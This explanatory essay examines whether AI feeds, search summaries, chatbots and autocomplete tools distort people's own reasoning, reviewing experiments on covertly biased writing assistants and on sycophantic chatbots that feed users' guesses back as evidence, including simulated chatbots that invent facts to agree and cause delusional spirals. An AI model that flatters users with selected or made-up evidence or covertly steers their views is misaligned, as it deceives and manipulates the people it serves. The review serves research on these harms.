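# Whether AI-shaped information environments distort people's own reasoning, and whether this can be detected

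## What it means for an AI system to distort someone's reasoning

People have always formed opinions from material that editors, teachers, neighbours, advertisers and others selected for them. AI systems now do much of this selecting, and they also summarise the material, discuss it with readers and suggest wording for readers' own writing. An AI-mediated environment consists of the search results, feeds, summaries, writing suggestions and conversations that such systems select or produce for a person. By early 2026 at least 700 million people used leading AI systems every week, according to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the evidence that drew on more than 100 experts.

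Bengio and colleagues discuss the effect of AI-shaped information environments in terms of autonomy, or the capacity for self-rule. On their account, autonomy involves authenticity (having values and motives that are one's own and do not come from manipulation or deception) and agency (the opportunity, ability and freedom to act on one's choices). Competence, the ability to understand, plan and regulate oneself, supports both. A biased or low-quality information environment threatens authenticity by distorting how people form beliefs and values, and threatens competence by interfering with informed reasoning. They also say that AI systems can make medicine and science easier to follow and help people discuss divisive topics constructively. They are cautious about the size of the harm because researchers have no agreed definition of autonomy in this setting, little access to records of real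 use and few long-term studies.

### One question and four tools

Suppose Ruth, who lives in a small town, wants to decide whether the town should ban wood stoves. She leans against a ban because her neighbour heats with wood and cannot easily afford anything else. Experiments have found most of the biases she encounters below.

She first comes across the subject in a social media feed that an algorithm ranks for her. The feed can introduce bias through its choice of sources. She may see several posts by a campaigner against stove rules and none by the local newspaper that printed the air-quality readings. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern on X, where the algorithm promoted conservative content and demoted posts by traditional media. They randomly assigned US users to the algorithmic feed or a chronological one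 for about seven weeks in 2023, and 4,965 people completed the study.

Their experiment also shows why a control group is needed to estimate an algorithm's effect. Among users who had been reading the chronological feed, about 25% of those assigned to the algorithm considered the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable by the end. Among similar users who stayed on the chronological feed (the control group), about 20% did. Because users were assigned at random, the difference of 5.5 percentage points is an estimate of the algorithm's effect.

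Ruth then types her question into a search engine and reads the AI summary on the results page. The summary can omit something that matters to her, such as the cost of replacing a stove. It can also influence her judgment by how it frames the facts. *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a medical treatment that people judge differently by its survival rate than by its mortality rate, even though the data are identical. The order in which the model processes its sources can also affect the summary. *Input Order Shapes LLM Semantic Alignment in Multi-Document Summarization* (2025) reports that an AI summary of several news articles tends to be closest in meaning to whichever article the model processed first. *Quantifying Cognitive Bias Induction in LLM-Generated Content* (2025) treats any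 systematic highlighting of one part of a source as a hazard for the reader, although it assumes that the highlighting affects the reader.

Xu, Dash and colleagues (2025) measured that effect in *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes*. They showed 2,004 people mock search pages on four debated health issues, with or without an AI summary that favoured one side. Attitudes moved towards the summary's side by about 0.25 standard deviations, where a standard deviation is the usual spread of answers in a group. Summaries that stressed benefits moved the average answer by 0.375 points, a quarter of the standard deviation of about 1.5 points. If answers follow a bell curve, a shift of this size would move a person from the middle of the control group to above roughly 60% of it.

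Ruth's question, however, is about support for a ban. Summaries that stressed harms moved policy support by 0.23 SD, while summaries that stressed benefits had no detectable effect on it. Placing the summary at the top of the page instead of the middle strengthened the shift in attitudes but made no significant difference to policy support.

Next she tells a chatbot that she is inclined to oppose the ban and asks whether that is reasonable. The risk here is sycophancy, an AI system's tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy. El-Sayed and colleagues describe how sycophancy could narrow what a person sees. In their example, an assistant that has picked up a user's doubts about human-caused climate change might produce fewer outputs that contradict those doubts.

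Finally, Ruth writes to the town council. She types "A ban would" and an autocomplete tool offers "hurt working families". She accepts because the phrase is close enough to what she meant. In experiments, biased suggestions like this have shifted both what people write and what they believe afterwards. Even if Ruth's beliefs don't change, the letter may misrepresent her. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) discusses a similar case. Someone who values a forest and understands the facts about it doesn't have time to comment on a plan to clear it, so they have an AI system draft the comment. If the draft doesn't reflect their position, their action no longer expresses their values.

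### Error, persuasion and manipulation

A distortion is a change in how a person weighs evidence or reaches a judgement that leaves them worse at judging what is true or what fits their own considered values. A factual error alone need not do this. If an AI search summary gives wood stoves' share of a town's winter soot as 60% when the true figure is 16%, a reader who believes it may still reason faultlessly from that figure, and learning the right one will correct the mistake.

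Distortion can happen without any false statement at all, through selective evidence: a set of true statements whose selection makes the whole misleading. A little arithmetic shows how. Suppose Ruth gives even odds, 1 to 1, to the claim that stoves are the town's main source of soot. She reads that an air monitor gave a high reading on a cold evening. Let the chance of such a reading be 80% if the claim is true and 40% if it is false. The likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false, is then 2. The rule for updating a belief is

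new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

so her odds become 2 to 1, a probability of about 67%.

Now suppose that the town has many monitors and the feed carries only the highest readings. Ruth would very probably see an alarming report whether or not stoves were to blame, so the likelihood ratio of seeing one is close to 1, and her belief should hardly move. If she instead counts five such reports at a ratio of 2 each, as though they were independent, her odds climb to 32 to 1, or 97%. Every report was true and she multiplied correctly, but she used the wrong ratio. To correct it, she needed to know how the feed picks its reports, and none of the reports included that information.

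Persuasion and manipulation are ways of influencing someone, and neither is the same as distortion. El-Sayed and colleagues use "persuasion" to cover both rational persuasion and manipulation. They class an AI output as rational persuasion if it is likely to change someone's beliefs, preferences or behaviour by providing relevant facts, sound reasons or other trustworthy evidence. They class it as manipulative if it is likely to do so by exploiting cognitive biases or misrepresenting information, in ways likely to degrade the person's decision-making. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, uses the word only for the rational kind. This narrower usage is clearer. Persuasion then means changing someone's mind by giving reasons that they can inspect and reject, and manipulation means deceiving them or bypassing their judgement. A chatbot that tells Ruth what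 poor households pay for heating, and cites sources, is persuading her. If it warns her that her friends will think less of her for supporting a ban, it is manipulating her.

El-Sayed and colleagues acknowledge that rational persuasion and manipulation are hard to separate in practice. For example, a fitness coach may cite proven health benefits and shame the client's body in the same session. They also accept that rational persuasion can do harm when information is incomplete. Honest reasons can then leave a person worse placed to judge, as when good arguments convince someone to feed a child a nutritious meal without knowing that the child is allergic to it.

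Definitions differ on whether manipulation requires intent. The 2024 definition of a manipulative output rests on its likely effects and does not mention intent. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) builds on that work but describes manipulation as *deliberately* circumventing a person's capacity to reason. A summary that leans towards the first article in the pile, without anyone having planned it, would fall outside the later definition. It could still distort Ruth's judgement, and a check only for deliberate manipulation would miss it. It would also be covert influence, meaning influence that a person does not notice while it happens, whether or not anyone intended it.

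### Distorted compared with what?

To call Ruth's reasoning distorted is to compare it with something, and there are at least three candidates for the standard.

Accuracy is the easiest standard to apply, because we can check whether her beliefs about soot moved closer to the measurements. It works poorly for her view of the ban, which depends partly on how she weighs clean air against her neighbour's heating bill. It can also be met in cases that look wrong. If a frightening, one-sided feed happens to push her to the correct figure, her belief is more accurate even though she reached it in a worse way.

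A second standard is what the person would conclude from the full evidence. This standard catches selective evidence, which checking each sentence for accuracy misses. But nobody reads the full evidence, and somebody has to decide what belongs in it. Experiments do not supply this baseline either. Akbulut and colleagues studied 10,101 people in the US, the UK and India. Some talked with a model, while a control group read information cards. The cards were also designed to favour one side, so the comparison measures what a conversation adds to one-sided reading, not how far people's conclusions depart from what they would conclude with full information.

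The third candidate is endorsement, meaning whether Ruth would stand by her conclusion after learning how the feed, the summary, the chatbot and the autocomplete tool had influenced her. Bengio and colleagues use a similar test when they describe rational persuasion as leading people to "authentically endorse" their new beliefs. Endorsement suits questions of value, where there may be no measurement to check against. Sharma and colleagues found users who had sent messages drafted by an AI system and later regretted them, in words such as "it wasn't me". But this test can fail, because a person whom months of flattery have made overconfident may endorse the resulting beliefs, and a person who dislikes AI may disown a sound belief.

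These standards often agree, and then the word "distortion" is uncontroversial. When they conflict, it seems most reasonable to judge factual claims by accuracy and values by endorsement, using the full-evidence standard as a check on both. Sharma and colleagues make roughly this division, separating inaccurate beliefs from value judgements and actions that do not fit a person's own values.

### Who is in a position to notice

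Users are often badly placed to notice a bias while an AI system is influencing them, even if an outsider might see it. Bengio and colleagues list an experiment in which fewer than 30% of participants detected the bias of a writing assistant they used. Users may even like conversations that an outsider would flag. Sharma and colleagues found that conversations rated as having moderate or severe potential for distortion received more thumbs-up ratings than the baseline.

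A reader of the transcript can see flattery, threats or a missing counterargument, but not what the user already knew or later did. Sharma and colleagues, who used an automated tool to rate 1.5 million conversations with the chatbot Claude, therefore report mainly the *potential* for distortion. They found severe potential for false beliefs in fewer than one conversation in 1,000. Transcripts also call for caution because Akbulut and colleagues found that the frequency of manipulative cues in a model's messages did not consistently predict whether people changed their beliefs or behaviour.

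Some effects appear only when researchers compare many people or many outputs. Gauthier and colleagues report that switching X users from the chronological feed to the algorithmic one moved an overall index of their political attitudes by 0.12 SD. No single user could have established this by introspection. Switching the algorithm off had no comparable effect, and self-reported partisanship did not change in either case. Similarly, a bias towards the first article in a pile is detectable only across many summaries. Such comparisons can show that a group changed but not which members changed, and they cannot by themselves distinguish distortion from learning.

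### Four views and what divides them

Researchers and commentators tend towards four broad views of how AI affects people's opinions. The first is that AI tools shift opinions without people noticing, through the information they select, how they frame it and the wording they supply. The second is that the danger lies in AI systems agreeing with users and so entrenching what they already believe. The third is that people's opinions are hard to change. Simon, for instance, argues that winning attention and changing a settled opinion are much harder than producing a persuasive argument. The fourth is that AI influences people mainly through facts and reasons, which would make much of that influence ordinary persuasion.

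The views overlap, and one person could hold both of the last two. They differ on whether AI changes how people reason or only what they conclude, and on whether effects found in the laboratory also appear in everyday use. They also differ on whether an AI-mediated environment is harder to inspect than another person's flawed argument, whether people can tell when it is influencing them, whether outside tests can find a distortion that users miss, and whether anyone can prevent or correct the distortion.

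## The case that AI tools shift people's views without their noticing

People who think AI tools shift opinions unnoticed rely heavily on the difference between hearing an argument and getting help with a task. If a campaigner knocks on Ruth's door and argues for a ban on wood stoves, she knows he is trying to change her mind, and she can ask who he works for and what he has left out. But when autocomplete suggests words for her letter to the council, they argue, she sees help with her writing and doesn't recognise the suggestion as an argument, so she doesn't question it as she would the campaigner's. Waldron (2023), in *Writing with AI help can shift your opinions*, quotes Mor Naaman, an information scientist at Cornell Tech: "The process of co-writing doesn't really feel like I'm being persuaded."

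Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023), in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, call this kind of influence latent persuasion. They compare it to a nudge, such as reordering the options on a form to make some choices easier, because a writing assistant makes some opinions easier to express than others. They think the assistant's influence is harder to spot, since anyone can see the order of options on a form, but users, policymakers and even developers may not know which opinions a model favours. Nobody has to intend the influence either, since a model may favour some opinions by accident, and which ones it favours may differ between users and products.

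The same reasoning applies to people who only want facts, such as someone who asks a chatbot about a strike in 1919 and has no particular reason to expect an argument. *How latent and prompting biases in AI-generated historical narratives influence opinions* (Shu, Karell and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes prompting bias, where someone instructs a model to take a side, from latent bias, which comes from the model's training and can appear in answers that look neutral.

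Naaman is also concerned about scale, because very large numbers of people use the same few models. He points out in Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues* that 20,000 people in Pennsylvania could be enough to flip an election. Extending his group's results to elections is speculative, because the experiments measured attitudes in a survey, and a small change in a survey answer may not change how someone votes.

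### From a suggestion to a belief

Proponents have described several ways in which a suggestion could end up changing a belief, and more than one may operate at once.

The most direct way an AI tool can shift people's views begins with them accepting its wording. Ruth accepted "hurt working families" because it was close enough to what she meant, a much easier standard to meet than whether she would have written it herself. *Reactive Writers* (Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues, 2026) reports that people applied this easier standard, based on interviews with 19 writers who had just used a deliberately opinionated assistant. The interviewers replayed each session and asked what the writer had been thinking at each point. One participant had planned to write mostly about the benefits of social media but accepted a series of critical suggestions because "they weren't wrong". Some took the polished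 prose as a sign of expertise. Participants generally felt in full control, since they could always delete or edit what they had accepted.

Next, stating a view may strengthen it. In *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* (Dolan, 2026), Sterling Williams-Ceci, who led the largest experiments on this question, lists three possible explanations. Under the first, cognitive dissonance, Ruth adjusts her opinion to fit her letter, which says a ban would hurt working families. Under the second, self-perception, she has no firm opinion and works out what she thinks partly by looking at what she wrote. Under the third, biased scanning, the arguments she has just worked with come to mind more easily when someone asks for her opinion.

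A suggestion may also crowd out a thought the user would otherwise have had. Writers normally pause to search their memory and plan the next sentence, and an inline assistant makes its suggestion during that pause. One person Bhat and colleagues interviewed complained, "I'm not thinking about what I'm writing. I'm reading the sentence," and took to typing fast enough that no suggestion could appear. Suppose a writer is about to recall that a friend's asthma gets worse every winter. If a suggestion appears first, that memory may never surface, and the writer is unlikely to notice that it is missing. This could happen even if the writer rejects the suggested words.

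### The first demonstration

Jakesch and his co-authors provided the first experimental evidence that writing with an AI assistant can change the writer's own opinion. They recruited 1,506 US adults through Prolific, an online platform that pays people to take part in studies, and asked them to write at least five sentences on whether social media is good for society. They randomly assigned participants to write alone, with an assistant that argued social media is good, or with one that argued it is bad. The assistant used GPT-3, an OpenAI model now several generations old, and its suggestions appeared about a second and a half after the writer stopped typing.

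A hidden instruction at the start of the text was not enough to make the model argue consistently, because the model drifted towards the writer's position when the writer argued strongly for it. The researchers therefore added a second hidden instruction just before the writer's latest sentence. With both instructions, independent raters judged that 86% of the full sentences the model suggested supported the intended side.

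The assistants strongly affected what people wrote. Participants with the favourable assistant were about twice as likely as the control group to argue that social media is good, and the critical assistant had an effect of similar size in the other direction. The effect on opinions was smaller. In a survey after the writing task, 45% of those who had used the favourable assistant said that social media is good for society, compared with 35% of the control group, a shift of 0.22 SD. The critical assistant shifted opinions by 0.19 SD.

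Part of the effect on the writing seems to come from paid participants accepting suggestions to finish sooner, since people who finished quickly showed larger differences. But those who spent four to six minutes on their post still differed from the control group by 0.34 SD in the opinions they expressed. Participants also wrote 63% of their sentences without accepting any suggested text, and the assistant supplied only 11.5% of sentences in full.

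Few people objected to the slant. Among those who agreed with the assistant, 10% said its suggestions were not reasonable and balanced, as did 30% of those who disagreed with it. Only about a third of the first group and a fifth of the second thought the assistant had affected their argument. The survey probably overstates how many people missed the bias. It asked whether the suggestions were "reasonable and balanced", and someone who found them reasonable could agree without considering whether they were balanced.

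### Two larger experiments

The 2023 study covered only one topic, chosen partly because people did not hold entrenched views on it. Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues followed it with two experiments on a total of 2,582 people, reported in *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues* (2026). They preregistered both experiments, meaning they publicly recorded their plans before running them.

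In the first experiment, 1,485 people wrote about standardized testing in education. According to Dolan, one group wrote without help and another received suggestions of about 24 words each from GPT-3.5, all favouring standardized tests. A third group had no assistant but read a list of the model's arguments before writing. An assistant might change minds simply by telling people things they had not considered. If so, reading the arguments, as the third group did, should shift views about as much as writing with the assistant.

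The assistant influenced people more than the same kind of material presented as static text. Compared with the control group, people who used the assistant moved nearly half a point towards its position on a five-point scale, where 1 meant "no", 3 meant "not sure" and 5 meant "yes". The average would shift by this much if almost half of the participants moved one step and the rest did not move.

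The second experiment, with 1,097 people, also dealt with a weakness in the 2023 design. Jakesch and his co-authors had not asked for people's opinions before the writing task because they feared people would feel committed to their answers. They asked participants afterwards what they had thought beforehand, and even these recollections leaned towards the assistant's position. Williams-Ceci and her co-authors measured opinions weeks before the task. Participants then wrote about the death penalty, voting rights for felons, genetically modified organisms or fracking. The assistant now ran on GPT-4, and its suggestions leaned liberal or conservative depending on the topic. Participants' attitudes again moved towards the assistant's position, while the control group's did not.

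Most participants were unaware of the bias and of its influence on them. Science News reports that roughly three-quarters called the suggestions "reasonable and balanced." That wording has the same ambiguity as in 2023, but in response to a more direct question, most people also rejected the idea that the assistant had influenced their thinking.

The researchers expected a warning to help, as warnings have against misinformation. They told some participants before the task that the assistant was biased, and others immediately afterwards. Neither warning reduced the shift, as Naaman says in Scientific American's *AI autocomplete doesn't just change how you write*.

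This result supports the idea that AI influences people differently when it helps them write than when it openly argues with them. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* reports that when ChatGPT openly tried to correct people's misconceptions about economics, those who perceived it as politically biased were harder to persuade. People can discount a model's claims in a conversation like that, but after writing an essay with a biased assistant, they have to work out which of their own sentences and thoughts to discount.

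The failure of the debriefing is harder to interpret, because two different explanations would produce the same survey answers. Participants who learned about the bias and kept their new opinion might have endorsed it, perhaps because they had come across a good argument. Or they might have wanted to correct for the influence but not known by how much.

### Evidence on the mechanisms

The comparison with static text is the most informative test so far because the researchers randomly assigned people to the two conditions. It shows that new information cannot be the whole explanation. The earlier study by Jakesch and colleagues provides weaker evidence for the same conclusion. If the assistant had gradually convinced people with good arguments, its effect should have grown over the course of the post, but people's writing already leaned towards the assistant's view in the first sentence. The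 evidence is weaker because a single striking suggestion could have changed someone's mind at the outset.

Seeing a suggestion while writing may be enough to shift people's views, even if they don't accept it. About 30% of participants with the assistant in the first 2026 experiment accepted none of its text, and their attitudes shifted too. These people selected themselves, so comparing them with the control group is less reliable than comparing the full groups. Still, in the 2023 experiment, people who disagreed with the assistant accepted fewer suggestions. If the same was true in the 2026 experiment, those who accepted nothing probably started out further from the assistant's position, which makes their shift more striking.

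To look for further signs that suggestions crowd out other thoughts, Bhat and colleagues analysed the logs of 1,291 sessions from the 2023 experiment. They used a language model to sort the writing and the suggestions into 20 topics, such as mental health. People were more likely to write about a topic when the assistant had raised it, even after the researchers accounted for text accepted directly from the assistant. But the assistant based its suggestions on what the writer had already typed, so some of the correlation may arise because writers who were already heading towards a topic prompted the assistant to mention it. A cleaner test would assign the topics of the suggestions at random.

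No experiment has separated dissonance, self-perception and biased scanning. Williams-Ceci acknowledges that her experiments were not designed to identify a specific mechanism, and she thinks knowing the mechanism would help in finding interventions that work. For instance, if an argument has influence because it comes to mind more easily, a warning might do little, and drafting one's own points before switching on the assistant might do more. Naaman drafts his own points first so that he knows the idea he starts from is his own.

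### History summaries that nobody asked to persuade

In all of these experiments the researchers instructed the assistant to take a side. The study by Shu and colleagues, a group based mainly at Yale, is important for this view because it included a condition without that instruction. They asked GPT-4o to act as a historian and teacher and summarise the Seattle General Strike of 1919, in which 65,000 workers stopped work for several days, and a set of student protests in 1968 that led universities to establish departments of ethnic studies.

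The 1,912 participants, sampled to resemble the US population on several characteristics, read about both events. Each person read either Wikipedia text or one of three sets of GPT-4o summaries: the default set, one with liberal framing or one with conservative framing. The researchers kept all the AI summaries factually accurate. After each summary, participants answered questions on related issues, such as when strikes are appropriate. The researchers scored the answers from 1 (extremely conservative) to 5 (extremely liberal).

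| Version read | Average opinion (1–5) | Difference from Wikipedia, in SD |
|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 3.47 | – |
| GPT-4o, default | 3.57 | 0.14 more liberal |
| GPT-4o, liberal framing | 3.67 | 0.28 more liberal |
| GPT-4o, conservative framing | 3.36 | 0.13 more conservative |

The default summaries thus moved opinion by about half as much as summaries with a deliberate liberal framing. This effect is small and less certain than the headline result suggests. When the researchers looked separately at liberal, moderate and conservative readers, they found no significant effect of the default summaries in any group. Small effects are harder to detect in smaller groups, so this alone would be weak evidence against an effect. But a further statistical analysis found moderate evidence of no effect within each group, which is hard to reconcile with an effect in the whole sample. The deliberate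 liberal framing, by contrast, moved all three groups by similar amounts.

Wikipedia may not be a neutral baseline. People who read GPT-4o's default summaries ended up with slightly more liberal opinions than people who read Wikipedia's text, but this doesn't establish which text was fairer. If Wikipedia's articles on these two events lean conservative, the default summaries might have corrected a bias instead of introducing one. The experiment also had no group that read nothing, so it cannot show how far either text moved people from their initial opinions.

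In the researchers' supplementary analyses, GPT-4o tended to frame a wide range of similar events in a liberal way, including anti-union protests and race riots, even without the instruction to act as a historian. This makes it less likely that the result is due to the particular two events studied, although the researchers measured the effect on readers only for those two.

Despite the baseline problem, the comparison is enough to show that the choice of source can influence opinion even when every version is accurate. The experiment does not show that the effect is a distortion, which would require evidence that the AI summaries left readers worse at judging the issues. Someone deciding between Wikipedia and a chatbot for a quick account of a strike probably doesn't think the choice bears on their politics. *AlphaGalileo's AI's hidden bias*, a press release on the study, describes the effects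 as modest but says they could compound for people who often use chatbots for facts.

### Paid volunteers, short sessions and biased tools

Critics can reasonably object that these online participants had little at stake. In the 2023 study, people earned $1.50 for a task that took about six minutes, and six in ten leaned liberal. Random assignment makes the comparison between groups fair, but the effect could be different for someone writing to her own town council about her neighbour's heating. She might read each suggestion more carefully, or she might be tired and in a hurry and accept more of them.

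Another possible problem, which seems minor, is that participants guessed what the researchers were looking for and answered to match. When Jakesch and his co-authors asked participants what they thought the study was about, only about 14% mentioned the assistant's effect on opinions. The 2026 experiments hid the key question among unrelated ones.

A more serious limitation is that both writing studies measured attitudes shortly after the task. Jakesch and his co-authors thought the shift was "likely transient", and Williams-Ceci says it is unclear whether the effect lasts for weeks or whether repeated use would add to it. Proponents argue that a single session understates the danger because people use these tools every day. They may be right, or people may get used to an assistant's habits and start to ignore them. An experiment with one session cannot distinguish these possibilities.

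The objection about deliberately biased tools has two answers. First, somebody might build such a tool. The experiments needed only a few lines of hidden instructions, and Naaman considers deliberate bias in AI products very plausible. Second, ordinary assistants also change what people seem to think, although in a different way.

Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026), in *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions*, tested versions of Claude, DeepSeek and ChatGPT without instructing them to favour any side. In the main study, 1,501 UK adults wrote paragraphs on political proposals. One of the models then wrote a paragraph expressing the same person's opinion, based on a numerical rating, a few bullet points or the person's own paragraph. The researchers asked the writers to edit the AI's version until it reflected their opinion. They edited it only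 23% of the time, and in 63% of cases they preferred it to their own paragraph.

A separate group of readers, who did not know that AI was involved, then judged the writers from these texts. With AI assistance, writers seemed 4.5 points more extreme in their political opinions on a 100-point scale, and 7.8 points more confident. The models changed readers' impressions least when they had a full paragraph to rewrite, but even then the impressions differed. All three models tended to change impressions in the same direction, so the effects would not cancel out across many users, as random leanings in different tools partly would. The shift was towards stronger versions of people's existing opinions, not towards the left or the right.

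Röttger and colleagues measured how writers came across to others, not whether the writers' own opinions changed. If stating a view strengthens it, approving a more forceful paragraph might make the writer's opinion more forceful too, but nobody has tested this with ordinary assistants. The results can also be read more favourably, since just over half of those who preferred the AI's paragraph said it reflected their opinion better than their own paragraph did. That may be true for people who find it hard to put a view into words.

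In a follow-up with 669 writers, some saw a notice that AI tends to make a person's political opinion seem more extreme. This warning also had no reliable effect on how often they edited the text or preferred it. The researchers take this as evidence that ignorance is not why people accept the changes. But a writer can know that AI text tends to exaggerate and still not notice the exaggeration in a particular paragraph.

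The effects may extend to people who never use the assistant, such as a councillor who reads Ruth's letter. In another follow-up, 7,996 readers rated their agreement with political proposals before and after reading a paragraph. Paragraphs written with AI moved them 1.41 points further on a 100-point scale than paragraphs by people alone. The difference was 2.87 points for the texts in which AI had most changed how the writer came across, and was not significant for those in which it had changed this only slightly.

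## The case that AI systems entrench what a user already believes

When Ruth asked the chatbot whether it was reasonable to oppose a ban on wood stoves, she also told it which answer she was leaning towards. People who think AI systems entrench users' existing beliefs see this as the main danger. Even if the chatbot has no opinion about stoves, it can mislead her by building its reply around her initial answer, because she may treat that reply as independent confirmation.

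Batista and Griffiths (2026), in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, contrast sycophancy with hallucination, where a model makes up something false. A sycophantic reply can contain only true examples, selected to agree with the user. Batista and Griffiths argue that this selective evidence can mislead even someone who reasons perfectly and has no wish to be proved right.

### How a guess comes back as evidence

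Suppose the town's soot comes mainly from either traffic or stoves, and Ruth is 60% confident that it is traffic. Bayes' rule, which also lies behind the odds calculation earlier, tells her how to learn from a new piece of evidence:

new p(h) = p(d | h) × p(h) / p(d)

Here h is a hypothesis, such as "traffic is the main source", and d is the evidence. Her confidence in h before seeing d is p(h), and p(d | h) is the chance of seeing d if h is true. The last term, p(d), is the chance she gives to seeing d, averaged over both hypotheses.

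Ruth asks a chatbot for examples, and there are two ways it might produce them:

- impartial chatbot: d comes from p(d | truth)
- sycophantic chatbot: d comes from p(d | h*), where h* is the guess Ruth typed

Ruth assumes the chatbot is impartial, so she applies the same rule in both cases.

Suppose soot peaks at rush hour on 75% of days if traffic is the main source and on 25% of days if stoves are. On all other days it peaks late in the evening. A rush-hour day then has a likelihood ratio of 3 in favour of traffic, and an evening day has a ratio of 1/3. Suppose also that stoves are in fact the main source. In a typical set of four examples, an impartial chatbot gives Ruth three evening days and one rush-hour day, which divides her odds on traffic by 9. A sycophantic chatbot gives her three rush-hour days and one evening day, which multiplies them by 9.

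| Examples seen | Confidence in traffic, impartial chatbot | Confidence in traffic, sycophantic chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 60% |
| 4 | 14% | 93% |
| 8 | 1.8% | 99.2% |
| 12 | 0.2% | 99.9% |

Ruth used the wrong likelihood ratio, as with the feed that carried only the highest soot readings. The sycophantic chatbot would have produced the same mix of examples whatever the truth was, so the right ratio was 1 and she should have stayed at 60%.

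Batista and Griffiths also prove that a group of such people learns nothing on average. In their model, each person states a guess with a probability equal to their confidence in it, so about 60% of people in Ruth's position say "traffic". The chance that the chatbot shows one of them a particular example is then exactly p(d), which cancels the p(d) in Bayes' rule and leaves the average confidence unchanged. In the first round, 55% of the group see a rush-hour day and rise to about 82%, while 45% see an evening day and fall to about 33%, so the average is still 60%. After many rounds, nearly everyone is almost certain of an answer, and for about 60% of them that answer is traffic, whatever the truth is.

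The model assumes that the chatbot adds no information of its own. A real chatbot might mention that stoves are a common source of winter soot, even while telling Ruth her guess is good. Whether sycophancy entrenches beliefs in practice depends heavily on how much outside information comes with the agreement.

### A guessing game with a chatbot

Batista and Griffiths tested their prediction on 557 people, using a version of a puzzle that the psychologist Peter Wason published in 1960. Participants see the numbers 2-4-6 and try to work out the rule behind them. Wason's rule was "increasing numbers". People who suspected "even numbers going up by two" tended to test sequences like 8-10-12, which fit their guess and so could not show that it was too narrow.

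In the new version, the rule was that all three numbers are even, and a chatbot running on GPT-5.1 supplied the further sequences. In each of three rounds, participants stated their guess and rated from 0 to 100 how likely it was to be correct.

| How the chatbot produced sequences | Found the rule | Average change in confidence |
|---|---|---|
| At random from a list of even numbers | 29.5% | −56.8 points |
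| To contradict the participant's guess | 14.1% | −20.6 points |
| To fit the participant's guess | 8.4% | +9.5 points |
| GPT-5.1's default behaviour | 5.9% | +5.4 points |

In a fifth group, where the chatbot had instructions to make participants feel intelligent and correct, 11.8% found the rule.

The result for the default chatbot matters most for this view, because nobody had told that chatbot to agree. People who used it found the rule about a fifth as often as those who saw random sequences, and they became more confident even though most of them were wrong. Some of the other differences in discovery rates are less certain, and the one between people whose sequences fit their guess and people whose sequences contradicted it could easily be due to chance. The evidence on confidence is stronger. More people in the random group failed to give a final rating (16.1%, against 1.8% of those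 whose sequences fit their guess), but the missing ratings are too few to explain a confidence gap of more than 60 points.

The game is closer to the model than to ordinary life, because participants spent about five minutes on an abstract puzzle, had little at stake and could learn about the rule only from the chatbot. Batista and Griffiths also suggest that the default chatbot may have interpreted a stated guess as a request for examples that fit the guess, in which case its replies were not flattery.

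### Delusional spirals in an ideal reasoner

The longer a conversation runs, the more chances a chatbot has to repeat the user's guess, which the user may then take as evidence. In *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026) tried to explain cases in which people became dangerously confident of outlandish beliefs after long exchanges with a chatbot. The Human Line Project has documented almost 300 such cases.

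They simulated a user who is unsure about a yes-or-no question, such as whether vaccines are safe. Each round has four steps:

1. The user states an opinion, choosing each answer with a probability equal to her confidence in it.
2. The chatbot privately sees two facts, each of which has a 60% chance of pointing towards the truth.
3. It reports one of them. When it is being impartial it picks at random, and when it is being sycophantic it makes whichever claim best supports the opinion she has just stated, even if it has to invent one.
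4. The user updates her belief by Bayes' rule, and the next round begins.

Suppose that on the same day, a study finds no link between vaccines and autism and a child has a severe allergic reaction to a flu shot. If a user says she is worried about vaccines, a sycophantic chatbot tells her about the allergic reaction or falsely claims that the study found a link.

The user started at 50%, and each conversation lasted 100 rounds. Chandra and his co-authors counted a conversation as a catastrophic spiral if she ever became at least 99% confident of the false answer. They varied how often the chatbot was sycophantic and ran 10,000 conversations at each level. Catastrophic spirals were very rare with an impartial chatbot. They were significantly more common when even 10% of replies were sycophantic, and they occurred in half of the conversations when all replies were sycophantic.

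The spiral comes from a loop in which the user's beliefs affect what she says, the chatbot's reply depends on what she says, and she treats the reply as impartial evidence. To test whether the loop matters, the researchers also simulated a chatbot that made random claims regardless of her opinion. It caused some spirals, but fewer than the sycophantic chatbot did.

They then tried two remedies. The first was to stop the chatbot from inventing facts, which reduced spirals but did not eliminate them, because the chatbot could still choose which true facts to report. The second was to tell the user that the chatbot might be sycophantic. This user knew exactly how a sycophantic chatbot chooses its replies, and she estimated from the conversation how often this one was being sycophantic.

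Knowing about sycophancy helped the user a great deal but did not fully protect her. Spirals were still more common than with an impartial chatbot when between 10% and 50% of replies were sycophantic. Above 50%, they became less common because she could tell the chatbot was unreliable and largely ignored it. A moderately sycophantic chatbot is more dangerous because it is sometimes informative, so she is right to give its replies some weight, and in an unlucky conversation that is enough to mislead her. Even when she knew about sycophancy, a chatbot that reported only true facts caused more spirals than one that could invent them, probably because selective truths are harder to recognise as sycophancy.

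Chandra and colleagues regard their ideal reasoner as an upper limit on how well real people could resist a spiral. This seems too pessimistic. The simulated user has no source of information besides the chatbot, never closes the app and treats every reply as evidence. A real person may reason less well but ask a doctor, or stop paying attention after ten minutes. Real people can also be worse off than the ideal reasoner. Like the simulated users in *Technological folie à deux*, they may have confirmation bias, a tendency to favour evidence for what they already believe. The simulations show that a spiral doesn't require bad reasoning, but they can't be used to estimate how common spirals are.

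### Advice after a quarrel

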